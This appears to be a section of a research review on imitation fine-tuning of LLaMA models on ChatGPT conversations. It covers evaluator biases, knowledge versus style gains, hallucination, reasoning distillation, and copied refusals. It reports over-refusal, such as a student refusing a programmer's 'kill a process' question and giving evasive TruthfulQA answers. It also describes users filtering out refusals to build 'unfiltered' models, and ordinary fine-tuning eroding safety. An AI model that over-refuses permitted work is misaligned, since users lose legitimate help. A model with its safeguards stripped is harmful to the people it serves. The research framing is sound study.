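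In one comparison, AlpacaEval and expert raters ranked two models differently. A 7B model trained on a mixture that included ShareGPT had an AlpacaEval win rate of 48.6 percent, compared with 43.4 percent for a 65B model trained only on human-written data. The expert raters judged each answer on its own, accepting it only if it met the request without significant errors or repetition, and they accepted more of the 65B model's answers.

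### Correcting for length

A more direct test is to change the length of one model's answers without changing the model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared these answers with the model's normal ones. The concise answers won 22.9 percent of the time and the detailed ones 64.3 percent. Length, or the detail that comes with it, can therefore change a win rate a great deal. But the same instructions moved the win rate of Alpaca-7B, a weak model, only from 2.0 to 2.9 percent.

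The researchers corrected for length with a statistical model that predicts how likely the judge is to prefer the tested model's answer:

P = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d/σ) + ψγ)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. θ is the tested model's general advantage over the reference model, and ψγ adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the typical size of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length matters less once one answer is much longer than the other.

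After fitting these numbers to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set d to zero to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference model's. For example, if θ were −0.5, the length term 0.6 and the instruction term zero, the model would win 52 percent of the time before the correction and 38 percent after it.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers had a win rate of 41.9 percent and its detailed answers 51.6 percent, a much smaller gap than before. The ranking of models also moved closer to the one from Chatbot Arena, an LMSYS website where visitors vote on answers from two unnamed models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with 38 models this increase could be due to chance. Arena votes are also an imperfect standard, because style can mislead people, as Gudibande and colleagues found with crowdworkers.

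*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) showed that asking a model for shorter or longer answers could still move its corrected win rate between 23 and 29 percent. The correction also doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may remove some credit that a longer answer deserves. It doesn't account for formatting or tone, which a model can also learn from ShareGPT.

### Style bias in newer judges

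Formatting has a large effect on judges' verdicts. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose, so an impartial judge would score zero. Soumik measured length bias in the same way, using answers that another model had expanded to almost three times their length without adding facts.

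| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57 percent of the time, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73 percent of the time. The human sample is too small to measure the gap precisely.

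Soumik also reports that position bias is now negligible, but tested this with two identical answers. Zheng and colleagues had found that even the strongly biased judges of 2023 called identical answers a tie. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, provide better evidence because they swapped answers that differed. They subtracted the verdict changes that occur when a judge gets the same prompt again. After this correction, swapping changed at most 6 of 100 verdicts for each of five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but at least 21 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

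The 2026 judges also gave padded answers lower scores, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had given them higher ones. Learning from ShareGPT to write long answers could therefore raise a model's score with one judge and lower it with another. Emotional tone still affected the newer judges' verdicts as much as the older judges'. However, GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone and may have made them less clear, so some of these verdicts may have been justified.

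Typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge, return a probability for each option without writing an explanation. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight and still found position bias in all of them. Averaging the probabilities from both orders removes it but doubles the cost. To counter formatting bias, Soumik recommends giving all answers the same format before judging. Telling the judge to reason step by step helped less. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49.

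## What fine-tuning adds to style and to knowledge

Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers quickly gives a model ChatGPT's style, which human raters and model judges both rate highly. It is harder to tell whether the model also gains knowledge. In May 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found no improvement on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. A month later, Zheng and colleagues reported that training on ShareGPT had raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score by 12 percentage points. Much of that gain probably came from the model getting better at multiple-choice questions, but no experiment has settled this.

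### How crowdworkers rated the imitations

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned the base models GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B. Their training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ShareGPT-Mix, the mixture of ShareGPT dialogues and other ChatGPT answers. About 70 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer.

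Human raters judged about 70 percent of the best model's answers to be as good as or better than ChatGPT's, and the quality at first surprised the researchers too. But the ratings soon stopped rising as the training set grew, while they kept rising with larger base models. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern but favored ChatGPT slightly more than the human ratings did.

The 70 percent figure counts ties as successes for the imitation model. It also excludes coding and non-English prompts, which were common in the training data, because the researchers thought crowdworkers could not check those answers reliably.

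### How much style the models copied

To measure style, the researchers compared ChatGPT's answers with those of LLaMA and three imitation models to the same prompts. They also had ChatGPT answer each prompt a second time, because the similarity between its two answers is roughly the best an imitation could achieve.

| Measure | LLaMA | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
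|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Tone changed fastest. After training on 20 million tokens, nearly every answer had an authoritative tone, and more data made no difference to this. List use took longer to learn but came within two points of ChatGPT's consistency.

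A question about reinforcement learning shows why this can mislead a reader. The question was how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, another method for training a program through rewards. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how good a situation is and makes learning more stable. ChatGPT explained this mostly correctly. The imitation model's answer had the same layout, with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but it incorrectly described standard REINFORCE, which has no critic, as using a separate one for each action. A crowdworker who had never studied the subject would have had little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

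### Factual accuracy

The researchers tested factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, with short answers from Wikipedia. They also trained models on NQ-Synthetic, a narrow data set made for this test. To build it, they started with ten question-answer pairs from the Natural Questions validation set and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar ones, with answers only a few words long.

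| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 15 |
| NQ-Synthetic | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the broad mixture widened LLaMA-13B's gap with ChatGPT from 11 points to 16, while training on the narrow data reduced it to 4. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one skill is far more practical than copying everything ChatGPT can do.

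The lower scores after ShareGPT-Mix don't prove that the models lost knowledge. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match with a reference answer, so a correct reply in a full sentence may count as wrong. According to the study's description of the test, three worked examples came before each question, but according to the results caption, there were none. A model trained on long chat answers would be most likely to write a full sentence if it had no examples to follow. The researchers suspect a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

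The gains from NQ-Synthetic may have a similar explanation. Its six thousand very short answers can contain only a small share of the facts in the test, so LLaMA had probably stored many of the answers already, and fine-tuning trained it to produce them in the expected form.

The ShareGPT-Mix models also failed to improve on the base model's scores on MMLU and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and sometimes scored lower. The researchers argued that ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had. Even their largest training set was thousands of times smaller than LLaMA's pretraining text, so they did not expect it to close the gap. They advised developers to focus on building better base models.

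### Vicuna's MMLU gains

Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on three versions of the Vicuna data. The full version had 257,000 segments. The second kept only the first round of each segment. For the third, they took conversations with GPT-4 that had at least three rounds, sorted them into 3,000 groups with a clustering program, and kept the most typical conversation from each.

| Training data | Tokens | Updates to the model | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
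|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 35.2 | 0.22 | 2.74 |
| Selected GPT-4 conversations | 4.8M | About 120 | 37.3 | 0.32 | 5.95 |
| First rounds only | 184M | About 6,000 | 44.1 | 0.30 | 6.04 |
| Full data | 370M | About 6,000 | 47.1 | 0.32 | 6.00 |

The number of updates for each set follows from its number of sequences, the batch size of 128 and the number of epochs. Training ran for five epochs on the selected conversations and three on each of the other two sets.

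Fine-tuning on 3,000 selected conversations worked as well as fine-tuning on the full data set on MT-Bench and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. The crowdworkers' ratings also levelled off early. On MMLU, however, the selected conversations added only 2 points, while the full data added 12. Fine-tuned on the full data, LLaMA-7B matched the unmodified LLaMA-13B, which scored 47.0. Fine-tuning also raised the 13B model's score, but only to 52.1.

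Zheng and colleagues concluded that the MMLU gain grows with the size of the data set. But their experiment doesn't separate the amount of data from the amount of training, because the model trained on the full data received about 50 times as many updates as the one trained on selected conversations. The comparison between first rounds and full data is cleaner, because both models were trained on the same number of sequences with the same number of updates. Doubling the tokens there added 3 points.

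### Why the two studies disagree

The two groups trained the same LLaMA models on ChatGPT conversations and gave MMLU with five worked examples before each question. Their methods otherwise differed in several ways:

| | Gudibande and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ShareGPT-Mix | ShareGPT only |
| Largest data set | 150M tokens | 370M tokens |
| Epochs | 1 | 3, or 5 for the selected set |
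| Sequences per update | 32 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻³, scaled by the size of each weight | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The amount of training may explain much of the disagreement. Over three epochs, the full Vicuna run processed about 1.1 billion tokens, seven times as many as the largest imitation run. The run on selected conversations processed only 24 million tokens and gained 2 points, which could easily be mistaken for no improvement. Training of the imitation models may have ended before a clear gain appeared.

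The learning rates are probably much closer in effect than their hundredfold difference suggests, because Gudibande and colleagues scaled each correction by the size of the weight it applied to. For a weight of 0.02, their rate would amount to 4 × 10⁻⁵, twice Vicuna's.

The learning rate rose from zero over the first 1,000 updates, but 20 million tokens provide only about 300 full batches. If the researchers used the same schedule for every run, the smaller runs ended while the rate was still rising. Models trained on less data would then also have received smaller weight updates, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of data size.

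The extra material in ShareGPT-Mix may also have mattered. No study has isolated the cause. Doing so would require training LLaMA on each data set with each group of settings.

The choice of benchmark explains some of the apparent conflict. On Natural Questions, a model has to recall a name or a date and write it in the expected form, while on MMLU it only has to choose one of four options. Zheng and colleagues did not report results on Natural Questions, so a model could have improved on tests like MMLU and declined on tests like Natural Questions without either group being wrong.

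### Better at multiple-choice questions

A model can encode a fact and still give the wrong letter on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU. Small models in particular tend to answer A regardless of the question. If chat training reduces such errors, the MMLU score can rise without any new knowledge.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined how much this affects comparisons between models. They tested 56 base models and found that those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones with the same amount of pretraining computation. After they fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, the difference almost disappeared.

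The newer models' advantage also disappeared when the researchers changed the format of the test. In the usual version of MMLU, the model sees all four options and picks a letter. In the alternative, called a cloze test, the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant advantage on the cloze test, so they were mainly better at multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

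One of their experiments indicates roughly how large this effect is. Fine-tuning older base models for a single epoch on the multiple-choice questions raised MMLU scores by an average of 8.6 points, close to the 9 points that LLaMA-7B gained from the first rounds of ShareGPT conversations. ShareGPT contains many requests to answer a question in a particular form, though it is not a collection of exam questions.

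Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, because they tested a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on ShareGPT. The fine-tuned model scored 45.3 percent on MMLU without worked examples, compared with 31.1 percent for the base model. On PARAREL, in which a model completes factual statements such as "X was born in Y", the score hardly changed, rising from 71.8 to 72.0 percent.

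The same contrast appeared in all ten fine-tuned models, each trained on a different data set. All of them improved on MMLU, by 2.5 to 14.2 points, while their PARAREL scores ranged from 2.2 points below the base model's score to 1.8 points above it. If fine-tuning had added much general knowledge, at least some of the models should have improved clearly on both tests. However, PARAREL covers only 38 kinds of simple fact, and MMLU also requires reasoning and specialist knowledge, so some learning could have gone unnoticed.

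Fierro and colleagues also examined the models' internal states as the models processed a statement. They translated the state at the subject's name into likely words, then checked how many of these words appeared near that name in Wikipedia. All the fine-tuned models produced more related words than LLaMA did. Fine-tuning seems to have made stored associations easier to reach, though it did not lead to more correct answers on PARAREL.

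Alpaca's result also fits this explanation. According to Zheng and colleagues, Alpaca-7B scored 40.1 on MMLU after training on 4.4 million tokens, compared with 37.3 for the model trained on 4.8 million tokens of selected GPT-4 conversations. GPT-4 contained much more knowledge than text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher model, so the teacher's knowledge can't explain why Alpaca scored higher. But Alpaca's data consisted of 52,000 short examples, which gave the model many more separate instructions to train on.

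A weakness of the explanation is that the five worked examples in the usual MMLU test already show the base model what to do. These examples may not be enough for a small model, since LLaMA-7B gained 12 points from fine-tuning on ShareGPT and LLaMA-13B gained only 5. A cloze test of LLaMA and Vicuna would test the explanation better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues included four versions of Vicuna in their study but report cloze results only for base models.

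### Test questions in the training data

Another possibility is that users had pasted MMLU questions into ChatGPT and shared the answers, which would have put part of the test in Vicuna's training data.

There is some evidence that this happened. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite Li and Flanigan (2024), who found small amounts of benchmark material in public versions of the Alpaca and Vicuna training data. LMSYS never released Vicuna's data, so Li and Flanigan presumably examined an unofficial copy.

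A small number of MMLU questions in the training data could not account for the whole gain. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so a rise of 12 points means about 1,700 more correct answers. If memorisation alone explained the rise, the data would have had to include at least that many questions that LLaMA-7B had got wrong, along with correct answers from ChatGPT. Larger models also tend to memorise more readily, but the 13B model gained less than the 7B model.

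The same concern applies to a later collection of chats from the LMSYS website. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used these chats to fine-tune Llama-2-7B. The base model scored 42.4 on MMLU, compared with 47.7 after training on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and 45.0 after training on 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen by user votes. The researchers warn that users may have entered questions from MMLU and MT-Bench.

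The second of these models gained 2.6 points, although its training data contained only 19 million tokens and no answers from proprietary models. Even with the warning in mind, a model evidently doesn't need a teacher that knows much more than it does to raise its MMLU score. The larger gain from OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers may reflect better teachers, but that data set also had almost twice as many tokens.

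### Why a better-informed teacher may encourage guessing

Gudibande and colleagues also warned that imitation could make a model less truthful. They drew on an argument, made earlier by John Schulman of OpenAI, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg, that fine-tuning works well when it trains a model to state facts it has already learned. But ChatGPT has learned many facts that LLaMA hasn't, so some of ChatGPT's answers contain facts that LLaMA can't work out.

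Suppose ChatGPT correctly gives the birth year of an obscure composer. A student model whose earlier training did not cover the composer can still reduce its loss on this answer by assigning probability to plausible years. If it spreads its probability evenly over 50 years, each year gets 2 percent and the loss on that token is 3.9. If it instead gives half its probability to "I don't know", each year gets 1 percent and the loss rises to 4.6. Training therefore penalises the honest reply, because ChatGPT did not give it.

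After many such examples, the student may learn the specific fact. It may also learn a more general habit of giving precise answers whether or not it has any basis for them. The training program treats a correct guess the same as an answer drawn from knowledge.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. If ChatGPT's response to a question is "I don't know" and the student could have answered correctly, training teaches the student to give that response instead of the correct answer. This is probably less common with LLaMA, which had less knowledge than ChatGPT on most subjects.

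### What happens when a model learns unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument with short factual questions. Hallucination here means giving a false answer as if it were true. They first checked which facts a base version of Google's PaLM 2 knew. For each question, they showed the model ten different sets of four worked examples and collected 170 answers. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, which was the case for 36 percent of the facts.

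They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the models on questions outside the training data. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when the models had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, models trained without the unknown examples were almost equally accurate.

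The harm came with longer training. After 50 epochs, the model had memorised everything, and its accuracy was lower the more unknown facts the data contained. A simple formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the fraction of the training set that consists of known examples the model has learned, and u is the same fraction for unknown examples. When half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0 percent at its best to 38.8 percent at the end of training.

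The most extreme case was a model trained only on unknown facts. On questions that the base model had always answered correctly, it got 95.6 percent right at its best point in training but only 55.8 percent after 50 epochs. The damage also spread to other subjects, so training on unknown locations could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. This suggests that it had learned to answer without relying on its existing knowledge, as the critics of imitation had predicted.

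Accuracy was highest after training on facts that the base model got right only some of the time, rather than only on the facts it knew best. These examples seem to have taught the model to use knowledge it could not reliably express before.

Gekhman and colleagues used one model, and they note that their method would need changes before it could be applied to long answers. Their result is also hard to apply to ShareGPT because Vicuna trained for three epochs, far fewer than it took for the harm to appear, but on a much larger data set. Nobody has measured how many of the facts in ShareGPT were unknown to LLaMA. The unchanged PARAREL score suggests that training on ShareGPT did little damage to simple, common knowledge.

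A separate experiment they describe is closer to the case of a student model with a better-informed teacher. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one model on answers from a pretrained model and another on answers from a version that could look up documents. The second set of answers presumably contained more information new to the student, and the model trained on it was less factual.

### Why "I don't know" has to match the student's knowledge

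In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how a model responds when it hasn't learned the answer to a question. They hypothesized that it copies the kind of response given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the training data, the correct answers were spread evenly from A to D for questions familiar to the model, but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the fine-tuned model favoured the correct letter when the subject was familiar. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the correct answer was.

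A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with three versions of the training data:

| Training answers | Behaviour on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions only | "I don't know" more and more often |
| The same number of "I don't know" replies, placed at random | No more "I don't know" replies than on familiar questions |

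The third version matters most for imitation. It had as many admissions of ignorance as the second, but they were unrelated to which questions the model could answer, so the model did not learn when to use them. ChatGPT's admissions in ShareGPT depend on what ChatGPT can answer, or on the rules OpenAI gave it, not on what LLaMA can answer. They are probably better than randomly placed admissions, since facts that are obscure to one model are often obscure to another. But they will miss many questions that ChatGPT can answer and LLaMA can't.

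Gekhman and colleagues tried the same remedy by replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, while the ordinary model got 43.0 percent of all the questions right. Out of 100 questions, the retrained model would get about 36 right and 22 wrong, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the ordinary model. A user who wants the most correct answers would prefer the ordinary model, but one who can't check the answers would do better with the model trained to say "I don't know". The remedy also kept accuracy on answered questions from falling during longer training.

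Applying this method to ShareGPT would be laborious, because a developer would have to identify every factual claim in long conversations and test whether the base model knew it. The alternative is to leave out unfamiliar material. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta did this with Llama 3 by keeping the fine-tuning examples consistent with the model's pretraining knowledge.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which a model learned a new fact and then became more likely to produce the words of that answer in unrelated contexts. This suggests that errors can come from a particular new fact turning up where it doesn't belong, as well as from a general habit of guessing. The paper notes that earlier studies mostly used short questions and mixed types of knowledge in training. Its own experiments separate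 those types and cover more than one kind of task.

### What reasoning distillation changed

The title of the 2023 imitation study calls the method a "false promise". Developers have since had great success with distillation, the general name for training one model on another's outputs, when those outputs include detailed reasoning.

In June 2023, Microsoft introduced Orca, a model trained on millions of answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, many of which included step-by-step reasoning. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna-13B, a model of the same size.

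DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 gave a much stronger demonstration. The company produced about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions by R1, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on them without any reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned 32B Qwen model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, so that it had to discover its own methods rather than imitate R1's, the model solved 47.0 percent.

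This contradicts a broad reading of what Gudibande and colleagues concluded in 2023. They listed problem solving among the abilities that imitation failed to improve, but imitation can improve it a great deal.

The difference comes partly from what the examples contain. A composer's birth year can't be worked out from the question, so a student model that doesn't know it must memorise it or guess. A worked solution consists of steps, many of which a capable student model can already carry out. Training teaches it to combine these steps, check the result and try another approach after a mistake. Developers can also discard solutions whose final answer doesn't match a known one, as DeepSeek did with its reasoning examples, but ordinary ShareGPT conversations offer few such checks.

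The student models had improved as well. LLaMA-13B was pretrained on one trillion tokens, while Alibaba reported 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, the family that DeepSeek used for most of its smaller models. Gudibande and colleagues had recommended building better base models. They had also limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and found that imitation worked well on narrow tasks, so the later results are less surprising than their paper's title suggests.

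Their warning about facts has held up better. Reasoning examples can teach a student model how to use its knowledge, but they are an inefficient way to supply knowledge it lacks. They now seem to have underestimated the commercial risk. They considered imitation a moderate concern for companies with a large lead, but Anthropic's accusations of February 2026 show that a leading developer treats large-scale copying of its model's answers as a serious threat.

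## Refusals, toxicity and identity copied from ChatGPT

Vicuna's training had no separate safety stage, but the model still learned to refuse harmful requests because some of the ChatGPT answers in its data were refusals, and training treats refusals like any other answer. Models trained on such data could also learn unwanted habits, such as claiming to be ChatGPT.

### How a student learns to refuse

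OpenAI trained ChatGPT to decline certain requests. Some of the conversations that users shared contained these refusals, and models fine-tuned on them became more likely to decline similar requests. ChatGPT often opened its refusals with the same few phrases, such as "As an AI language model", so the wording was easy to learn. Hartford's blog post *Uncensored Models* compares the process to a big brother teaching a little brother how and when to refuse.

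Learning when to refuse is harder, because the conversations don't include OpenAI's policies and the student has to infer from examples which requests to refuse. Suppose the data contain many refusals of questions about killing people and few answers to programmers who want to kill a frozen process. A student can lower its loss by associating the word "kill" with refusals, and may then refuse to help a programmer, which researchers call over-refusal.

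### Less toxic text than ChatGPT's

In their comparison of twelve data sets, Wang and colleagues measured toxicity with ToxiGen, a collection of prompts designed to elicit hateful statements about particular groups of people. They used 500 prompts for each of 14 groups and used a separate classifier to label each response as toxic or not.

| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Toxic, 7B (percent) | Toxic, 13B (percent) |
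|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA) | – | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Baize | ChatGPT, talking to itself | 77.2 | 41.2 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Mixture of human-written sets | People | 51.8 | 76.9 |

The models trained on ShareGPT produced less toxic text than ChatGPT, whose answers they learned from. ChatGPT scored 27.7 percent and GPT-4 scored 10.6 percent. LLaMA's high scores overstate how toxic it would be in ordinary use, because the prompts were already hateful and a base model tends to continue in the same vein.

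The two Alpaca sets make the cleanest comparison because they contain the same instructions. Training on GPT-4's answers reduced the 7B model's toxic output to 3.9 percent, while training on text-davinci-003's left it at 63.2 percent. The teacher's answers evidently matter a great deal, although GPT-4's were also about two and a half times as long. Baize shows that having ChatGPT as the teacher isn't enough to keep toxic output low. ChatGPT wrote both the user's messages and the answers in that set, so the set probably contains few requests that ChatGPT would refuse.

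The 7B student also shared some of ChatGPT's weaknesses. It produced the most toxic text about women (26.0 percent) and people with physical disabilities (21.6 percent), the same two groups for which ChatGPT's rates were highest (84.0 and 78.0 percent). LLaMA-7B's rate for women, by contrast, was among its lowest. The student seems to have learned from ChatGPT which subjects call for caution and applied that caution more strictly.

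Wang and colleagues suggest that their models overfitted to refusals and declined any prompt that was even moderately toxic, whereas OpenAI's models balanced caution with helpfulness. ToxiGen scores alone can't confirm this, because a refusal and a friendly sentence about the group in the prompt both count as non-toxic.

Gudibande and colleagues found a similar trend with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings taken from web text. They scored the models' continuations with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. Models trained on more ChatGPT data produced less toxic continuations. They attributed this to the models learning to abstain as ChatGPT does. They were sceptical about imitation in general but considered this a real benefit. A developer with a strong base model can copy a teacher's safety behaviour without paying people to write examples of it.

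### More truthful but more evasive

TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, provides better evidence of over-refusal. One classifier labels whether each answer is truthful, and another labels whether it is informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative. The main score is the share of answers that are both.

| Model | Truthful (percent) | Informative (percent) | Both (percent) |
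|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.4 | 96.7 | 23.6 |
| With ShareGPT | 68.5 | 76.4 | 45.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | 30.8 | 95.1 | 26.2 |
| With ShareGPT | 68.5 | 91.2 | 60.0 |
| LLaMA-30B | 35.7 | 92.0 | 28.3 |
| With ShareGPT | 81.4 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 45.2 | 85.8 | 31.2 |
| With ShareGPT | 76.6 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| ChatGPT | 79.2 | 96.0 | 75.2 |

These figures come from Wang and colleagues' detailed breakdown. Their summary lists LLaMA-13B at 23.6, which would make the gain from ShareGPT slightly larger, but they seem to have swapped the 7B and 13B scores there. If 30.8 percent of the 13B model's answers were truthful and 95.1 percent were informative, at least 25.9 percent must have been both, which is more than the 23.6 listed.

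Four percent of ChatGPT's answers were uninformative, compared with 9 to 29 percent of the students'. Fine-tuning made the 7B and 30B models much more evasive than their base models, the 13B model slightly more so, and the 65B model no more so. The 30B student was the most truthful of the four but scored lower than the 13B student because it avoided so many questions. Wang and colleagues say this is why TruthfulQA scores did not rise steadily with model size.

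Evasion can't account for the whole improvement, though. The final column includes only answers that are both informative and free of the misconception, and the 13B model's score there more than doubled after training on ShareGPT.

### Data sets without the refusals

Some users disliked the refusals and removed them from the data. Hartford describes deleting as many refusals and "biased answers" as possible from the training data for another chatbot, WizardLM, then training the model on the rest in the same way as before. He adapted a script that others had written for Vicuna. In one refusal he reproduces, the model declined to assist with espionage after a prompt that ended "Good luck, Agent", apparently part of a spy game.

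People called the ShareGPT version of this data "unfiltered" because a model trained on it would lack ChatGPT's restrictions, even though making it required more filtering. In the Hugging Face discussion *sharegpt dataset*, a user called winglian asked for a model trained on this version because it had fewer "as an AI model" replies. Another user recommended vicuna-13b-free, which already used an earlier release of the data. Wang and colleagues used a version cleaned only of web markup, so their toxicity results presumably come from data that still contained refusals.

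Little systematic evidence exists on how the unfiltered Vicuna models behaved. They probably refused much less often, since LLaMA had no other examples of ChatGPT's refusals to learn from. They probably also produced more toxic text when prompted to, as the models trained on human-written data did.

Filtering out every reply that contains "As an AI language model" also removes accurate statements about what a chatbot can't do. ChatGPT used the phrase to decline harmful requests, but also to explain that it couldn't look up today's weather or had no personal experience of a subject. A model trained without these explanations may be more likely to make up an answer when asked about the weather. LMSYS's own cleaning script had a milder version of this effect. It discarded conversations that mentioned OpenAI or ChatGPT, which removed refusals that cited OpenAI's policies but kept those that used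 neither name.

### How durable the refusals are

The same refusals in the training data can affect base models differently. Wang and colleagues trained eight base models on the same data mixture, which included ShareGPT. On ToxiGen, LLaMA-13B produced toxic text 0.1 percent of the time, LLaMA-7B 10.6 percent, Llama-2-7B 39.9 percent, and Pythia, an older model of similar size, 56.9 percent. Llama 2 did better on most of the other tests, so a stronger base model doesn't guarantee that refusals will transfer well.

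Later training can also weaken refusals unintentionally. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary, harmless instruction data. Both models then complied with harmful requests more often. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) suggests this happens because safety training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer and had much less effect on later tokens.

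Those models had gone through dedicated safety training. Vicuna had only copied another model's refusals, so its own were probably no more robust. A developer who fine-tunes such a model for a new purpose therefore needs to retest its refusals afterwards.

### Why a student says it is ChatGPT

A language model can't look up its own name or maker, so when a user asks, it predicts a likely answer from its training data, as it would for any other question. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can therefore identify itself correctly only if its developers have trained it to.

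A LLaMA-based chatbot that called itself ChatGPT had almost certainly learned to do so in fine-tuning, because most of LLaMA's pretraining text came from web pages collected between 2017 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. In shared conversations, ChatGPT often introduced itself or mentioned OpenAI while explaining what it could do. The cause is less clear with newer base models, which can make the same mistake without any fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers because their pretraining data may include millions of web pages that quote or discuss it.

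Discarding conversations that mention ChatGPT doesn't teach the model its own name, so the Vicuna team added a small set of fixed questions and answers to the training data. FastChat's script combines questions such as "Who are you?" and "Who created you?" with several answers that name Vicuna and LMSYS. If the question is whether the model is ChatGPT or another well-known chatbot, the answer is no, followed by the correct name. Using several wordings makes the model less likely to learn the reply to only one exact question.

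Such examples work best for questions close to the ones on the list. A model may still get its identity wrong when the question is indirect or in another language. Li and colleagues cite reports that Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, identified itself as Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot. Some developers also put the correct identity in a system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen's default system prompt names the model and its developer, Alibaba Cloud. Vicuna's template mentions only "an AI assistant", so its answer depends on its training.

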